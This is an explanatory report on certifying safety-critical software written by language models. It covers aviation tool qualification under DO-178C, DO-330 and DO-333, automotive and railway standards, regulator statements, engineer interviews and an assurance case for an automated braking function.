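In aviation, the verifier's qualification level depends on which checks the proof replaces. If it replaces only the source code review, TQL-5 is enough. If the company also uses it to justify dropping some tests, a level A or B program needs a TQL-4 verifier. Pothon explains that DO-178C relies on several successive filters to catch errors, and that a tool used to remove one of them has to be more dependable. TQL-4 requires a description of all the tool's functions and verification that the tool matches it. The Forum for Aeronautical Software notes that the tools used to build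 or check a TQL-4 tool may also need qualification if nobody verifies their output. A team that can't get this evidence from the verifier's supplier can still qualify the verifier at TQL-5 and keep the tests.

### What a full check includes

The model can go without qualification only if someone verifies everything that matters about its output. According to Pothon, DO-178C requires source code to meet the detailed requirements and contain no undocumented functions. The code must also fit the software architecture, be verifiable, follow the coding standard and trace back to requirements. Finally, it must be accurate, which includes its worst-case execution time, stack use and floating-point arithmetic.

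A proof that the function brakes whenever $v^2/(2a) \geq d$ covers only part of this list. It would not reveal an unrequested diagnostic mode that the model added, as long as the braking command stayed correct. It might not cover rounding either. Other tools can check the coding rules, running time and stack use, but each may need qualification too.

An unqualified generator with a qualified checker also saves less work than a qualified generator. A company using a qualified generator such as KCG may be able to skip some tests of the generated code, because the tool's makers have already done equivalent ones. Pothon says an unqualified generator allows no such reduction, even when another tool checks its output. A company therefore can't skip those tests just because it trusts the language model.

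An applicant with a formal proof may be able to drop some dynamic tests. AbsInt, a company that sells analysis tools, says in *Relation to safety standards* that DO-178C allows formal methods to complement or replace dynamic testing. Under DO-333, the applicant must justify the assumptions behind each analysis and the claim that the method is sound, meaning that it never reports a property as true when it may be false. The applicant must also use DO-333 together with DO-178C.

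However good the proof is, some work remains:

- **Requirements validation.** Someone has to decide whether the car should brake at full force when another car is close behind. Pothon notes that validating the software requirements is outside even DO-178C and belongs to the engineering of the whole system. AdaCore's *Summary of contributions to DO-178C/ED-12C objectives* likewise says that the company's tools mostly help with the lower stages of development, from design to integration.
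- **Traceability.** Each requirement needs a link to the code that implements it and the evidence that covers it, and each piece of code needs a link back. Forge keeps such links automatically, from the written requirement through the Java and the extracted models to the proof, but a link doesn't show that the code is right.
- **Independent review.** At the highest levels, someone other than the author has to do much of the verification. A tool can do part of it, but a person still has to judge the specification and the assumptions.
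- **Tests on the target hardware.** These can reveal a late decision, a wrong sensor connection or a chip that differs from its model. DO-333 doesn't let a proof replace all such tests.
- **Configuration control.** The company has to show that the car runs exactly the version that passed. It needs to record the versions of the specification, verifier and compiler and the options they used. A record of which files a language model wrote also helps to show that all of them went through the full check.

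### What regulators have said so far

The binding rules in aviation are the airworthiness regulations, and DO-178C is one accepted way to comply with them. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) states that using DO-178C is not mandatory, but an applicant who chooses it must follow it in all applicable respects. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* recognises the same documents in Europe. Their tool rules don't depend on how a tool works inside, although neither was written with language models in mind.

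The clearest recent statement on AI tools is in a discussion paper that EASA presented to Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September 2026. It proposes a risk-based test for AI tools used by approved organisations. A tool whose output is fully and independently verified "may not require qualification". If a safety-related activity relies on the output without that check, the organisation should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. This extends a principle already used in DO-178C to AI. The paper creates no obligations, and the word "may" leaves open whether a fully verified tool needs qualification.

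Most of the other new aviation documents concern AI in the product or in operations:

- EASA's first proposed rules on trustworthy AI, published in November 2025, cover systems that learn from data. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* reports that the agency plans to extend the framework to generative AI later.
- In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a draft of its third concept paper on AI for comment. It adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation in which a human may not be present.
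- The FAA has a roadmap for AI safety whose main purpose is to assure AI in aircraft and related systems for use in flight.

Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists tools as a separate item in EASA's plans for 2024 to 2027, so more specific guidance on coding models may come from work on that item.

ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026), workshop slides from a project on Linux in safety applications, lists the main documents for cars and industry. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers AI in road vehicles. ISO 22440, on functional safety and AI, is more relevant because it has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools, which could settle how an assessor should treat a coding model. It was still a draft in June 2026, and until it is finished, companies have to apply the general tool rules of ISO 26262 and IEC 61508. Neither of these is a law, but customers often require them by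 contract.

Railway companies can likewise apply the tool classes of EN 50128 and its successor, EN 50716. In nuclear power and medicine, the best-known recent documents cover AI that is part of the system rather than AI that writes its code. The nuclear regulators of the United States, Britain and Canada published joint considerations for AI systems in nuclear applications in 2024, and the US Food and Drug Administration published draft guidance on medical devices with AI functions in January 2025. Companies in both industries still have to rely mainly on their industry's general software rules for conventional code that a model wrote.

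### What engineers told interviewers

Nouri and colleagues showed their lane-change pipeline to engineers from two carmakers and interviewed each for 30 to 60 minutes. The paper reports 12 experts in one place and 11 elsewhere, and the roles it lists add up to 12. The experts included three system safety experts, two verification engineers and three product owners. All had at least five years' experience in automated driving, and the average was 12 years.

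Seven experts rated the tool "very useful" and the rest rated it "useful". Eight said it would reduce developers' workload, and four said it could improve the description of a function early in development. But they insisted that people review and test any code meant for production. One expert warned that the model lacks information about the larger system in which a function will run, so it may drift from the intended goal. Another stressed that the quality of the feedback is limited by the quality of the traffic scenarios.

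The engineers were less worried about reading generated code than Nouri and colleagues had expected from the research literature. Three who had reviewed such code said it was easy to understand, and one found it easier than code written by people. None agreed that it was needlessly complex. But all agreed that models misunderstand specialist terms, such as those in ISO 21448, a standard on hazards that arise without any malfunction. Such misunderstandings matter more for safety than awkward code does, because a clear program based on the wrong meaning of a term could easily pass a review.

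They also thought that people make many of the same mistakes, and recommended the tests and reviews that companies already use. Most weren't worried about confidentiality, because some providers promise not to train on customers' data. Kirchner and Knoll, however, had chosen a small local model to keep data confidential. One regarded copyright as a real legal risk, since generated code may reproduce someone else's. Another suggested using formal methods to validate the code.

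The ratings are weak evidence of usefulness because the experts watched a recorded demonstration and were questioned by the people who had built the tool. The experts' insistence on review is more convincing because it went against the interviewers' interest in automation. The paper states that nobody used the pipeline or its code in production, and calls for a full tool qualification process.

Nouri and colleagues reject a proposal to skip system design and system testing when a language model writes the code. They argue that both people and models can handle only limited complexity, and that dividing a system into levels and modules keeps it simple enough to review.

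*Culture Clashes* (2026), published by the engineering society SAE, analyses possible uses of language models throughout the development of safety-critical systems. It predicts large efficiency gains but warns that the models still make errors and that their output may not meet the required quality. Wei and colleagues, who built Forge, write that accepting generated code with minimal review offers "no path to certification". They call the evidence from their own verifiers a step towards certification.

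### An assurance case with proofs and simulations

Engineers usually bring such evidence together in an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For the braking function, the main claim might be that it is safe enough for one car model on dry and wet roads up to 130 km/h. It could rest on five smaller claims:

| Claim | Evidence | Strongest objection |
|---|---|---|
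| The requirements are right | Hazard analysis, and simulation with traffic designed by another team | No team can think of every traffic situation |
| The specification matches the requirements | A person approves it before any code exists and tries wrong answers that it must reject | If one model drafted the specification, code and tests, all three may contain the same mistake |
| The code meets the specification | A proof from a qualified verifier, rechecked by a second checker | The reviewers can't read the proof |
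| The car behaves as the proof assumes | Brake measurements on a track, hardware-in-the-loop tests and monitoring while driving | The tests cover only some cars, roads and weather |
| The car runs the code that passed | Configuration control and tests on the finished control unit | Every new version of the model could require a new approval |

Proof is the main evidence for only one of these claims. Simulation contributes mostly to the first and fourth, where proof is weakest, so the company should not do less simulation just because the proof succeeded. Simulation and proof support each other less if the simulator relies on the same assumptions as the proof.

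When a qualified tool checks an unqualified one, DO-330 advises avoiding common causes of error, either by having different people develop the two tools or by using different technical approaches. Pothon adds that tools that share a library are too similar. By the same reasoning, two agents that run on one language model don't count as independent. A proof checker does count as independent of a language model because it works very differently, but it can't detect a misread requirement.

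The company can reduce this risk by having a person write the specification and another team build the simulation. People can also misread a requirement in the same way as each other, so the fair comparison is with a human team that shares an office and a set of assumptions.

Reviewers have to be able to read the specification, the list of assumptions and the evidence that qualifies the checker. In the braking example, the central requirement is a single inequality. It matters less that reviewers can't read the proofs. Nobody reads the machine code a compiler produces either, and a proof of several million lines would be unreadable even to the specialists who built the checker.

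The objection is stronger against Forge, which takes many of its contracts from the generated code and never requires developers to read them. To use such evidence at ASIL D, a company would need at least one reviewer who understands the notation and did not write the requirements or the prompts.

A company can avoid most of the trouble of new model versions by leaving the language model unqualified and checking all its output. An update then changes nothing about code that has already passed, and code from the new version goes through the same checks as code written by programmers. If the company qualified the model instead, every update would be a change to a qualified tool, and the FAA guidance calls for an impact analysis when a tool or its environment changes. This would be a heavy burden because AI companies release new versions every few months.

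A change to the braking function requires an impact analysis and fresh verification, whether a person or a model makes the change. A new version of the verifier also requires an analysis, and the team may have to repair proofs that no longer pass.

This answer fails if a language model also does some of the checking. In Amazon's Dafny prototype, for example, a mistake in the model's English summary of the specification could hide a fault. The model would therefore be a verification tool as well as a code generator, and in aviation it would need qualification to at least TQL-5 unless someone checked the summary. Each update to the model would then matter, and a company hosting the model might change it without notice. Qualification would also be hard, since GPT-5.3-Codex accepted about a quarter of its own faulty specifications when it reviewed them. The simplest solution is to let language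 models suggest errors for people to investigate, but never to count a model's approval as evidence.
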